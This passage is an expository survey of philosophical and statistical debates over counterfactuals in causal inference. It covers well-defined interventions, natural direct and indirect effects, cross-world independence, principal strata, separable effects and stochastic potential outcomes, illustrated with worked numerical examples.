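The Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele offered an answer. VanderWeele (2018), in *On Well-defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework*, and in an appendix to that letter, defines a hypothetical intervention as nothing more than the specification of a state X = x, which may be contrary to fact. The intervention is well defined for an outcome Y and a population if the following holds for each person i:

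X = x, together with the laws of nature and everything else that is true of the universe, leaves only one possible value, Yₓ(i).

(The definition also allows one probability distribution in place of one value, for cases in which chance leaves the outcome open.)

For an obese woman in country A, the intervention "normal weight" includes a state of the universe in which she exercises and another in which she smokes. If she would survive in one and die in the other, the intervention is ambiguous for her, and one such person makes it ambiguous for the population. If she would survive in both, it is well defined for her even though nobody has specified how she lost the weight. Adding whatever part of the state of the universe decides the outcome, such as "and does not smoke", removes the ambiguity.

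VanderWeele also distinguishes whether an intervention is well defined from whether it is feasible. We can easily imagine a person with one different genetic variant and everything else the same, so an intervention on the variant is well defined even if nobody can perform it. "Take pill A" is easy to carry out but may be ambiguous if the pill works differently in the morning and in the evening. Human actions usually make good treatments because we can imagine one action being different without much else changing. It is harder to imagine changing only a town's temperature from 30 to 40 degrees, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might have to be different too, and the outcome may depend on how they differ.

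Ambiguity also depends on how finely a researcher measures the outcome. If two versions of a treatment lead to systolic blood pressures of 121 and 126, they give different values of Y when Y is the pressure itself, but the same value when Y records only whether the pressure is above 130.

The definition specifies when Yₓ has one value but gives no way to check whether it does, and VanderWeele acknowledges that philosophers dispute what the laws of nature are. For studies of ambiguous treatments, he suggests reading the estimate as a weighted average over versions, as in the two countries above. This requires that, given the measured covariates, nothing unmeasured affects both which version people get and their outcomes. That condition is hard to judge if nobody knows what the versions were.

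### The effect of weight itself

Pearl thinks the discussion confuses a state with the means of producing it. His *do-operator*, written do(X = x), stands for an imaginary minimal intervention that sets X to x and changes nothing else except what responds to X. On this view, the effect of weight doesn't depend on whether people lose weight through diet or exercise. These methods do have side effects, but those are not effects of weight.

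One can split the death rates in the example accordingly. Suppose that a normal weight in itself lowers the risk of death by 3 points. Exercise then lowers it by a further 2, surgery raises it by 1, and smoking raises it by 8:

| Method | Risk if obese | Effect of weight | Side effect of method | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 10% | −3 | −2 | 5% |
| Surgery | 10% | −3 | +1 | 8% |
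| Smoking | 10% | −3 | +8 | 15% |

The three death rates would be the same if weight had no effect and the side effects were −5, −2 and +5, so they do not establish this split. But if smoking harms obese people as much as others, obese smokers should die at a rate of 18% under the first split and 15% under the second, so their actual death rate could distinguish the two. A researcher who records smoking as well as weight can therefore treat smoking as an ordinary confounder, as Lundberg also suggests.

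Pearl wants the figure of 3 points for a practical reason. If you knew that obesity had no effect on anything you cared about, you would turn down a drug whose only benefit was to reduce obesity, whatever studies of diet and exercise had found. He adds that, by Hernán and Taubman's criterion, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, though doctors routinely measure it.

He objects to VanderWeele's treatment of temperature for the same reason. The do-operator would change the temperature of one town while leaving the wind and the neighbouring towns as they are. This gives a definite answer within a model, but the situation it describes may be physically impossible, since a town ten degrees hotter than its surroundings would soon have different winds.

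Holding everything else fixed also does not help if the state that the treatment sets is itself ambiguous. Dong's example is total cholesterol, whose two main components are LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A total of 200 could be 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 130 and 70. An intervention that sets only the total leaves open which combination a patient gets, even if it has no side effects. Pearl concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which he would ideally describe by many factors together. He holds that the joint effect of these factors is well defined whether or not anyone can measure them. That can be true even if a study that recorded only body mass index has not estimated this effect.

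### Robins's defence of vague counterfactuals

Robins and Greenland discussed vagueness in their 2000 comment on Dawid's article. Philosophers such as David Lewis had defined the counterfactual outcome under a treatment as the outcome in the possible world closest to the actual one in which the person received that treatment. According to Hernán and Robins, this definition makes consistency true automatically, because the closest world in which the person received their actual treatment is the actual world. But for a treatment the person did not receive, the choice of closest world is always somewhat vague. Robins and Greenland agreed that Lewis's account is often useful, but for observational studies they wanted to replace the closest world with a description of the intervention. A counterfactual is then as vague as the researcher's description of the intervention and the comparison.

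Robins and Greenland accept that every counterfactual is vague to some extent, and they don't count this against the framework. A question about the effect of obesity on mortality is vague without further description, and a method that answered it with one exact number would hide the vagueness. Robins and Michael Weissman defended the same position in 2016 in "Counterfactual causation and streetlamps", a reply to Vandenbroucke and colleagues.

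A more precise description of the treatment can answer this objection, but not Dawid's. If the researchers in countries A and B replace "reaches a normal weight" with "reaches a normal weight by an hour's exercise a day", they both find a death rate of 5%. But no further detail about the exercise would show how one person's outcomes with and without it are related. In the running example, even if one specified the dose, the manufacturer and the hour at which patients take the drug, the share who recover only if treated could still be anything from 28% to 49%.

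Avoiding counterfactual outcomes does not remove the vagueness either. The 7.6% and 11.6% are death rates in two groups of people, and the calculation did not pair one person's outcomes under two treatments. Dawid would still have to decide what F = 1 means for weight loss, just as Rubin would have to decide what Y(1) means.

Sex and race are the hardest cases for the remedy of describing the treatment more precisely. One can make "if she had been a man" precise by specifying a change to the name on her application, her upbringing or her chromosomes, and someone could at least imagine measuring the effect of each change. But a person who wanted to know the effect of being a woman may feel that none of these effects answers the question. Holland would answer that no causal question remains, while Pearl would answer that a causal model can state one without mentioning any manipulation.

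## Are outcomes that combine two incompatible treatments meaningful?

A precise description of each treatment settles what Y(1) and Y(0) refer to. Researchers who want to know how a treatment works often need another outcome, one that many people could not have under either treatment. Knee replacement surgery, for example, may improve older people's lives by helping them walk faster or in other ways, such as by reducing pain. To separate these effects, a researcher can ask how patients would fare if they had the surgery but walked at the speed they would have without it.

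Andrews and Didelez (2020) use surgery as an example in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. Let X be treatment (1 for surgery, 0 for no surgery), M walking speed (1 for normal, 0 for slow), and Y quality of life (1 for good, 0 for poor). M is a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment may affect the outcome. It has its own potential outcomes, and M(0) is the speed at which a patient would walk without surgery. Y(x, m) is her quality of life if someone set her treatment to x and her speed to m. The *nested outcome* Y(1, M(0)) is her quality of life with surgery, but at the speed she would have had without it.

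Grace would walk slowly without the surgery and normally with it. Her outcome is Y(1, 1) with surgery and Y(0, 0) without it. Her nested outcome, Y(1, 0), would occur in neither case. For a patient who would walk at the same speed either way, the nested outcome is Y(1), but a trial does not show which patients these are.

### Dividing an effect into two parts

Suppose that a large randomised trial gives these invented results, and that nothing else affects both speed and quality of life among patients in the same arm:

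| | Walk at normal speed | Good quality of life, normal walkers | Good quality of life, slow walkers | Good quality of life, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| No surgery | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Surgery raises the share of patients with a good quality of life by 26 percentage points. The nested outcome divides this effect into two parts:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = (E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]) + (E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))])

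The first bracket is the *natural direct effect*, the effect of surgery if every patient kept the speed she would have had without it. The second is the *natural indirect effect*, the further gain from the change in speed. Robins and Greenland had defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect".

A simpler measure, the *controlled direct effect*, compares surgery with no surgery when everyone walks at the same speed. Here it is 10 points at either speed, but in general it can differ between speeds, and then there is no single figure to subtract from the total. Pearl (2001) wanted a definition that would also work in such cases. He described it as a measure of how causes act under natural rather than experimental conditions.

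To calculate the nested outcome, researchers usually reason that without surgery half of the patients would walk normally and half would walk slowly, so 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% would have a good quality of life. The natural direct effect is then 60 − 50 = 10 points, and the natural indirect effect is 76 − 60 = 16 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from walking faster.

### Cross-world independence

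That calculation applies the 80% to the patients who would walk normally without surgery. But 80% is the rate for all patients who have surgery and walk normally. The two rates need not be equal unless a patient's speed without surgery is unrelated to how she would do after surgery at a given speed:

Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0) for each m

The assumption that Y(1, m) and M(0) are independent is called *cross-world independence* because Y(1, m) belongs to a world in which the patient has surgery and M(0) to one in which she does not.

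If researchers could set both surgery and speed, one experiment would give them the 80% and the 40%. A second experiment, without surgery, would show that half of the patients walk normally. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Pearl regarded cross-world independence as the key to combining two such experiments. No further experiment can establish this independence, because nobody both has the surgery and goes without it. Robins and Greenland allowed one exception, a crossover trial in which each person goes through both conditions and returns to her original state in between. Knee surgery rules out such a trial because a surgeon cannot restore the old knee. A patient's speed just before the operation is only a substitute for M(0), because without surgery she might have slowed down later.

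The next table shows how much depends on the assumption. Each row is a population in which half of the patients would walk normally without surgery. The entries are the shares who would have a good quality of life after surgery, if someone set their speed:

| Population | Normal walkers without surgery, set to normal | Normal walkers without surgery, set to slow | Slow walkers without surgery, set to normal | Slow walkers without surgery, set to slow | Average of Y(1, M(0)) |
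|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Genetic marker | 95% | 45% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Lowest | 60% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Highest | 100% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

In every row, the two groups together average 80% at normal speed and 40% at slow speed, so any experiment would give the same results whichever row is true. The nested outcome is the average of the first and fourth percentages. It can be anywhere from 30% to 90%, so the natural direct effect can be anywhere from −20 to +40 points.

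Robins and Richardson derived the general limits, which work like the bounds on the probability of benefit. If q is the share with M(0) = 1, and p₁ and p₀ are the average outcomes under (1, 1) and (1, 0), then

max(0, q + p₁ − 1) + max(0, p₀ − q) ≤ E[Y(1, M(0))] ≤ min(q, p₁) + min(1 − q, p₀)

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes these limits as valid but possibly wider than necessary. In this example they are as narrow as the data allow, because the last two rows of the table reach them.

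Those two populations are peculiar because in each of them one group would do better walking slowly. Ruling that out narrows the range to 40–80%. The natural direct effect then lies between −10 and +30 points, so its sign is still unknown.

### How independence can fail unnoticed

The "genetic marker" row follows a hypothetical case from Andrews and Didelez, in which a marker damages natural knees and slows people down. The marker doesn't affect the speed of people with an artificial knee, but it worsens surgical scars, which lowers quality of life. In the table, the carriers are the half who would walk slowly without surgery.

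Among patients who have surgery, the marker affects quality of life by worsening scars, but it doesn't affect speed. Among those who don't have surgery, it affects speed, but there are no scars. Because the marker never affects both speed and scarring in the same arm, a search for confounding in either arm would find nothing. But a patient's speed without surgery, M(0), still shows whether they carry the marker and so whether they would scar badly. The true direct effect is 65 − 50 = 15 points and the indirect effect is 11, so the usual calculation is wrong to make the indirect effect larger.

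Andrews and Didelez simulated such a marker under 327,680 combinations of settings. When the outcome was either good or poor, the usual formula was off by no more than about 4 percentage points in the settings they considered plausible. An error of that size can still be large relative to a small effect. In one case, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7, while the bounds ran from −42 to +57. Andrews and Didelez know of no marker with all of these properties, so the simulation shows how large the error could be but not how often it occurs.

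The formula can also be right when independence fails. If scars lower carriers' outcomes by 20 points at either speed, with 90% and 50% for non-carriers and 70% and 30% for carriers, the nested outcome is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, as before. Robins and Greenland pointed out that independence is unnecessary if surgery changes each patient's outcome by the same amount at any speed. But the trial can't confirm this condition for individual patients because it shows only averages. In the marker population, surgery adds 10 points on average at both speeds, yet for non-carriers it adds 25 points at normal speed and 15 at slow speed.

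### Robins's model and Pearl's

Robins and Pearl can draw the same causal graph for the knee trial, with arrows from surgery to speed, from speed to quality of life, and from surgery directly to quality of life, but they attach different assumptions to it. Robins's 1986 model, the "finest fully randomised causally interpretable structured tree graph" (FFRCISTG), assumes that Y(1, m) is independent of M(1) and that Y(0, m) is independent of M(0). Each assumption concerns patients under one treatment, so an experiment that set their speed could refute it. The model makes no assumption about how Y(1, m) relates to M(0), so it gives only the range from 30% to 90%. Single-world intervention graphs represent this model.

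In Pearl's structural causal model, speed and quality of life each have their own background factors:

M = f(X, u_M)

Y = g(X, M, u_Y)

Most users assume that u_M and u_Y are independent. A patient's speed without surgery is f(0, u_M), and her quality of life with surgery at speed m is g(1, m, u_Y), so the assumption implies cross-world independence and the answer is 60%. With the genetic marker, u_M and u_Y are related because both include the marker, but the data within each arm look the same as they would if the factors were independent.

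Even in Pearl's model, independent background factors are sometimes not enough to identify the nested outcome. Surgery relieves pain, which probably both slows patients and lowers their quality of life. The nested outcome combines the pain a patient would have with surgery, which affects her quality of life, and the pain she would have without it, which affects her speed. The model does not determine how these two levels of pain are related in the same patient. One remedy is to assume rank preservation for pain.

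De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows the same gap in a trial of different doses of a drug. Two models with independent background factors can predict the same results for every trial but pair a patient's outcomes at two doses in opposite ways. De Lara therefore proposes that analysts state the pairing separately, as an arbitrary choice that no data can refute.

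Richardson and Robins object that the assumption of independent background factors is untestable and adds an enormous number of conditions that are unnecessary for most purposes. The assumption also lets researchers calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the variables could reveal, which they think cuts the connection between experiments and causal inference. They think this violates Holland's rule, "no causation without manipulation".

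Richardson, Robins and Pearl (2010) debated the point in *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations*. Robins and Richardson treated which counterfactuals are well defined as a separate question from whether to make assumptions that no trial could confirm, even in principle. Pearl replied, much as he had to Dawid, that counterfactuals rest on physical laws and so are well defined before anyone thinks of an intervention. Newton, for example, attributed the tides to the moon's attraction without considering how to move the moon.

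This answers the first question better than the second. Newton's law also applies to falling objects and planets, where people can check it. No comparable evidence supports the claim that a patient's speed without surgery is unrelated to how badly she would scar with it.

### Rubin's objection and principal strata

Rubin's first difficulty with the nested outcome is whether anyone could ever have it. In his framework, a potential outcome belongs to a treatment that someone could assign. If a study assigns only surgery, walking speed is itself an outcome, and under no assignment does Grace have the surgery and walk slowly. The lecture slides *causal effects*, using his terms, require anyone who speaks of direct and indirect effects to describe two interventions, one on the treatment and one on the intermediate variable, and how units come to receive each combination. In the abstract of *Direct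 and Indirect Causal Effects via Potential Outcomes* (2004), Rubin complains of "a great deal of imprecise discussion" of the subject.

Rubin (2007), in *Dealing with Multivariate Outcomes in Studies for Causal Effects*, warns against Fisher's mistaken recommendation to adjust crop yields for the number of plants that came up on each plot. In Rubin's invented trial, a new fertiliser adds one plant to every plot and changes no plot's yield. Half of the plots would have 2 plants with the old fertiliser and 3 with the new one, and would yield 10 either way. The others would have 3 and 4 plants, and would yield 12 either way. Among plots with 3 plants, those with the new fertiliser yield 10 and those with the old one yield 12, so the adjustment makes the new fertiliser appear to lower yields directly by 2.

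This counts against Fisher's adjustment more than against the nested outcome, because something about the plots, perhaps better soil, produces both more plants and higher yields, and Pearl would also insist on adjusting for it. Rubin's table has no column for the yield of a plot with the new fertiliser and the old number of plants, so Rubin calls the direct effect here "a matter of definition", with zero as the obvious choice.

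In 2002, Rubin and the biostatistician Constantine Frangakis proposed instead comparing Y(1) with Y(0) within *principal strata*, which are groups of units that have the same pair of values M(1) and M(0). In the knee example, one stratum contains the patients who would walk normally with or without surgery, so any effect on their quality of life cannot come from a change in speed. Treatment does not alter which stratum a patient belongs to, and the comparison never requires an outcome like Grace's Y(1, 0).

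### Outcomes that death cuts off

Principal strata are especially useful when patients die before anyone can measure the outcome. Rubin met this problem in the early 1990s as a consultant on a trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, in which many patients did not live the two years until their assessment. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates it with an invented population and a quality-of-life score:

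| Stratum | Share of patients | Score with treatment | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Survive only if untreated | 20% | dead | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | dead | dead |

In a trial, 60% of the treated patients survive, with an average quality-of-life score of 700, and 40% of the untreated patients survive, with an average of 750. The treatment raises the score by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it, the only group whose members have a score in both cases. Comparing all treated survivors with all untreated survivors wrongly suggests that the treatment lowers quality of life by 50 points, because most of the treated survivors are very ill people whom the treatment has kept alive.

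In Rubin's account, a dead patient's score is undefined, not missing. Recording it as zero would require judging how bad death is compared with a life of poor quality, and he notes that a weak 90-year-old and an Olympic athlete might judge this differently.

Nobody can observe which stratum a patient belongs to, because that depends on survival under both treatments. The survival rates of 60% and 40% are compatible with any share of "survive either way" from 0 to 40%, for the same reason that a trial cannot determine the probability of benefit. Rubin prefers to address this by measuring characteristics that predict survival, though few real measurements are as informative as the one in his example. There, the four strata had average scores of about 800, 500, 900 and 300 before treatment, with little variation within each, so researchers can infer a patient's stratum from the earlier score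 and recover the true effect of 200.

Assumptions can also narrow the range of possible effects, but with more risk. Without any assumptions, the effect in Rubin's example lies between −200 and +200. If a researcher wrongly assumes that the treatment never kills anyone, the range becomes −150 to 0. If she also wrongly assumes that those who would survive either way are the healthiest survivors in each arm, it becomes −50 to 0, and neither of these narrower ranges contains the true effect.

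The first of these assumptions is easier to accept in other settings. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that telecare does not shorten older people's lives. Anyone who survives without telecare must then belong to the group who would survive either way, and anyone who dies despite it to the group who would die either way. We still don't know which group each of the other participants belongs to.

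### Groups nobody can see

Principal strata have become common in medical trials. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* describes their use as one strategy within an international framework for defining what a trial measures. Its example is the effect among people who would complete whichever of two treatments they were assigned, and it warns that placing anyone in that group requires untestable assumptions.

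*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises the same objection more sharply and traces it to Robins, among others. A principal stratum is an "unknown subset of the population" that may be small or empty, and estimating an effect in it relies on cross-world assumptions that no experiment could falsify. In a panel discussion recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen discussed an HIV vaccine trial that estimated the effect on viral load in people who would become infected with or without the vaccine. "You have no idea who those individuals are," he said, and the same is true of the next population to receive the vaccine. Devan Mehrotra, whose team had made this effect the main target of the trial, objected to suggestions that people should avoid principal strata as soon as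 they hear the term.

The vaccine team had a real problem, because simply comparing infected people in the two arms could mix different kinds of people, just as comparing survivors does. But an effect in an unidentifiable group is of limited use to a doctor, who cannot tell whether her patient belongs to it.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Vansteelandt, in *Discussion of "Principal stratification designs"*, also question whether the strata show anything about how a cause works. In their example, a psychiatrist believes that tense, controlling people are more likely than relaxed people to die in hospital after a car accident, because the loss of control harms their hearts. To test this, a researcher looks at people who would have an accident whichever personality they had, and finds that the controlling personality raises their mortality.

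The psychiatrist may still be wrong. Perhaps controlling people avoid all but the worst collisions, while relaxed people have many minor ones. The same person would then have a more serious accident with a controlling personality, and the difference in mortality would come from the crash. Recording the type and severity of the accident would address this, but almost nobody would have exactly the same accident with either personality, so the stratum of people who would is nearly or completely empty.

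Robins and his co-authors think that, with such detailed records, the pure direct effect (Pearl's natural direct effect) is often reasonably well defined and distinguishes pathways better than principal strata do. Robins therefore does not consider Y(1, M(0)) meaningless. Its clarity depends on how clearly the mediator is described, much as the clarity of an ordinary potential outcome depends on how clearly the treatment is described. He objects to exact values for it that depend on an untestable assumption.

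### Giving the parts of a treatment separately

One way to avoid that assumption is to change the question. Suppose each patient's speed were set by lot after surgery, with the same 50% chance of normal speed that unoperated patients have. Then 60% would have a good quality of life in every row of the table of populations, because the lottery is unrelated to scarring. Andrews and Didelez list several measures of this kind and warn that the resulting direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. These measures also don't describe patients who keep the speed they would have had without surgery.

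Robins and Richardson suggested another way, which stays closer to the original question. They divide the treatment into components that could be given separately, and Andrews and Didelez call the resulting effects *separable effects*. Suppose, for example, that nicotine damages the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the smoke damages it only in other ways. The outcome a smoker would have with her non-smoking blood pressure is then the outcome she would have if she smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, so the nested outcome becomes an ordinary outcome of a treatment that people could receive.

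Suppose that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have high blood pressure. Among smokers, 20% of those with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it have a heart attack, which makes 16% of all smokers. The formula used for the knee patients predicts that 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13% of people on nicotine-free cigarettes would have one. A trial could test this prediction by giving people those cigarettes and counting the heart attacks.

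It could also expose the kind of hidden link that the genetic marker represents. Suppose the 30% who would have high blood pressure as non-smokers owe it to an inherited trait, which raises blood pressure only in people who take no nicotine. Suppose also that smoke is about 2.4 times as dangerous to people with the trait. In a trial of ordinary cigarettes against none, the trait never affects both blood pressure and heart attacks in the same arm. Among people on nicotine-free cigarettes it affects both, and about 15% of them would have a heart attack, which would show that the prediction of 13% was wrong.

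Separable effects also help with outcomes that exist only for patients who survive. If one component of a treatment affects survival and another affects only quality of life, researchers can give all patients the same survival component and vary the other. The survivors in the two arms are then comparable, so researchers don't need to know who would have survived under both treatments. A difference in survival between the arms would show that the assumption that the second component doesn't affect survival was false.

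The approach makes substantial assumptions. Researchers must be able to identify the treatment's components. One component must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and the other must not affect the mediator. Until a trial gives the components separately, a figure like the 13% also requires that no unmeasured trait affects both the mediator and the outcome.

Knee surgery does not meet these conditions well. A sham operation, with an incision but no new joint, would leave patients' speed roughly unchanged and show the effect of the scars. But a new joint also relieves pain, so a sham operation would leave out part of the direct benefit. To test the 60% figure, a surgeon would need an operation that relieved pain as much as a new knee does but left each patient walking as fast as she would have without surgery, and no such operation exists.

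## Is there a fact about what would have happened if chance plays a part?

Nested outcomes, principal strata and the probability of benefit all require each patient to have one definite outcome under a treatment she did not receive. If chance affects who recovers, she may not have one. Philosophers have argued over the same question since the late 1960s, mostly using examples about coin tosses.

### Would it have landed heads?

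The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that, for any condition that could have held, either a given outcome would have followed or it would not have. Philosophers call this principle *conditional excluded middle*. For Anna, who took the drug, it implies that exactly one of these statements is true:

- If Anna had not taken the drug, she would have recovered.
- If Anna had not taken the drug, she would not have recovered.

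So Y(0) has exactly one value for her, 1 or 0. Conversely, anyone who gives every patient a fixed Y(1) and Y(0) accepts Stalnaker's principle for those two treatments. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) describes this uniqueness assumption as a main reason for Dawid's criticism of the framework.

David Lewis rejected the principle because two possible worlds can be equally close to ours. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. A world in which both are Italian seems no closer than one in which both are French, so Lewis held that neither "if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" nor "if they had been compatriots, Bizet would not have been Italian" is true.

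The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* sets out a probabilistic argument for Stalnaker's principle. If a fair coin is never tossed, most people put the probability that it would have landed heads at 50%, and likewise for tails. The two statements cannot both be true, so their probabilities add, and the probability that one of them is true is 100%, as the principle implies. A follower of Lewis can answer that 50% is the chance the coin would have had, not the probability that a statement about how it would have landed is true.

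Stalnaker attributed the case of the composers to vagueness about which world is closest. Each way of removing the vagueness makes one of the statements true, but no fact makes one of these ways the correct one. On this view, if every pairing that fits the two recovery rates in the running example is acceptable, "between 28% and 49% of patients benefit" is true, but "35% benefit" is neither true nor false.

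Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* discusses two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, a thief steals a coin after it is tossed but before anyone sees it, and two people disagree about how it landed. One of them is right, though nobody will ever know which. In the second, the thief steals the coin before the toss, and they disagree about how it would have landed. Stalnaker saw little reason to say that either is right. Hájek thinks both are wrong, because if the toss is a matter of chance, there is no particular way the coin would have landed.

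Hájek argues that even a very high chance of an outcome does not make it true that the outcome would have happened. Suppose a 99.9999% chance of heads were enough to make it true that a coin would land heads. Then each of 100 million such tosses would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of that is only about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so it is almost certain that at least one would land tails, and the same rule implies that they would not all land heads. By this reasoning, a doctor may not write Y(0) = 1 just because a patient was almost certain to recover untreated.

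Hájek takes quantum mechanics to imply that nearly every event involves some chance, and concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are false, though people may still reasonably assert them. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, avoids this conclusion by postulating facts about what would have happened that nothing else explains and nobody can observe. Such facts would fill every gap in a table of potential outcomes, but Dawid objects to entries of this kind.

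### Potential outcomes that are chances

Hájek's argument does not apply to statements about chances. If someone had tossed the coin, it would have had a 50% chance of heads, and Anna may likewise have had a 21% chance of recovery without the drug. A *stochastic potential outcome* is a chance of this kind. Sander Greenland used the idea in 1987 and developed it with Robins in 1989 and 2000. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) extended it.

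Let p₁(i) be the probability that patient i recovers if treated, and p₀(i) the probability that she recovers if untreated. The average treatment effect is the mean of p₁(i) − p₀(i). In the running example, the treatment could raise every patient's probability of recovery from 21% to 49%. Each patient would then have an effect of 0.28, which is impossible with fixed outcomes. The treatment could also raise the probability from 10% to 90% for half the patients and lower it from 32% to 8% for the other half.

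*Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) explains that if chance plays a part in outcomes, estimates of average effects stay the same, though their interpretation changes slightly. The paper also treats a person's choice of treatment as subject to chance. A patient offered a drug might have a 60% chance of taking it, so she would not be a complier or a refuser by nature.

Some conclusions about individuals also hold when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that 30% of people with two particular gene variants develop a disease, but only 10% of people with either variant alone do. If outcomes are fixed, at least 10% of people would develop the disease with both variants but not with either one alone. VanderWeele and Robins proved that evidence sufficient to show two causes working together in one mechanism when outcomes are fixed is also sufficient when outcomes depend on chance.

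In the post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman lists fixed potential outcomes as one of the two parts of SUTVA and agrees with Spiegelman's objection that real outcomes are stochastic. Rubin's assumption, as described in the first section, rules out different versions of a treatment. Even when the version is fixed, Y(x) has a single value only if chance plays no further part in the outcome.

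### Hidden numbers

*A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021) records an exchange between Gelman and the biostatistician Andrew Vickers. Vickers imagined that everyone must toss two coins and anyone who throws a head dies. Removing one coin lowers the risk of death from 75% to 50%, but Vickers argued that there are no hidden types of people who would or would not respond to the removal. Gelman replied that it seems possible to define the potential outcomes in every case, though he partly agreed about the coins.

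One can define the counterfactual outcomes in more than one way. If the remaining coin would have landed the same way whether or not the other was there, removing a coin saves 25% of people and kills nobody. If each person would have made a new, independent toss, it saves 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% and kills 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%. Either way, the risk of death falls from 75% to 50%.

The same construction works for any model with chances. Give each patient a hidden number u, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and let her recover with treatment if u is below 0.49. For recovery without treatment, the cut-off is 0.21, and a researcher can apply it to the same number, to a second independent number, or to 1 − u:

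| Number that decides recovery without treatment | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| The same number, u | 28% | 0% |
| An independent number | 38.7% | 10.7% |
| The opposite number, 1 − u | 49% | 21% |

Mathematicians call each of these pairings a *coupling*. Every row gives recovery rates of 49% and 21%, and so does a model with no hidden numbers in which chance decides the outcome after treatment. If patients differ in their chances of recovery, they have different cut-offs. Treating the same person repeatedly would not distinguish these explanations either, since someone who believes in fixed outcomes can assign that person a new number for each headache.

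Data therefore cannot show whether outcomes are fixed or a matter of chance, or which coupling is right. Theorists who need only some joint distribution of potential outcomes can ignore whether those outcomes are fixed. For example, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves results that hold for both fixed and stochastic potential outcomes.

The philosopher Hugh Mellor drew a stronger conclusion in *Chances and Conditionals* (2018). He argued against Hájek that chances are compatible with hidden variables that settle what would have happened, and so do not make counterfactuals false. Hájek answers that if a hidden fact settled the toss, the toss would not be a matter of chance. The coupling argument shows that a patient could have a hidden number, but it provides no evidence that she has one.

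### Beckers's compromise

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Sander Beckers of University College London agrees with Dawid that nobody should assume universal determinism, but he thinks counterfactuals can be meaningful without it.

Pearl adds an unobserved *response variable* that determines which of the four recovery patterns a patient follows. Beckers argues that if this variable stands for real features of a patient, Pearl has to assume that such features always exist, and that if it is only a label, the share of patients who benefit is an artifact of the notation.

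Beckers therefore considers only models that meet two conditions. First, every variable must stand for a real property of the world, and it must make sense to set each variable separately. Second, the model must be *causally complete*, meaning that it leaves out no cause that would add information about the outcome.

One might expect a complete model of a deterministic world to be deterministic too. Beckers shows that this is not always so, and an invented gene illustrates his argument:

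1. The gene has variants A, B and C, which nothing can divide further, and it alone decides how patients respond. Patients with A recover only if treated, those with B recover either way, and those with C never recover. B and C are equally common.
2. Researchers record only whether a patient has variant A. Among the patients without A, half recover in each arm, apparently by chance.
3. To remove the chance while keeping their variable, the researchers must add another variable, W, that separates B from C.
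4. Since it must make sense to set each variable separately, W must also be able to take either value in patients with variant A. There would then be two kinds of A.
5. But A is indivisible, so no real difference separates the two kinds. W is therefore not a real property, and the model has no realistic deterministic extension.

The obvious remedy is to record the variant itself. Beckers replies that this advice is little use without an independent criterion for choosing variables.

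For models like this one, Beckers replaces the response variable with a separate variable for each potential outcome and makes these variables independent. If nothing distinguishes the patients in the running example, the probabilities of benefit and harm are again 38.7% and 10.7%. Independence is usually unrealistic because general health affects both outcomes, but his models already include health as a cause, and once a model includes every real cause, nothing else links the two outcomes.

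Only the outcome under the treatment received describes something real. The other outcome is a formal device, and it adds no information because it is made independent of the observed one. If a treated patient recovers, the probability that she would have recovered without treatment is still 21%.

Beckers had reached this position in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* without using potential outcomes. Suppose that a patient has a 49% probability of recovery with treatment, but she goes untreated and stays ill. A deterministic model fixes whether treatment would have cured her, while his model leaves both possibilities open. Once she has stayed ill, the probability that she stays ill untreated becomes 100%, but her probability of recovery with treatment is still 49%.

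The computer scientists Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern proposed another method in 2024. They keep Pearl's deterministic models but allow only those in which a patient's responses to different treatments are independent, given the causes in the model. The probability of each recovery pattern is then a product:

| Pattern | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.49 × 0.21 | 10.3% |
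| Recovers only if treated | 0.49 × 0.79 | 38.7% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0.51 × 0.21 | 10.7% |
| Never recovers | 0.51 × 0.79 | 40.3% |

Beckers proves that this method and his new one give the same probability for every counterfactual. Both in effect select the independent coupling from all those that fit the data. He prefers the independent coupling because every other one includes a dependence that corresponds to nothing real.

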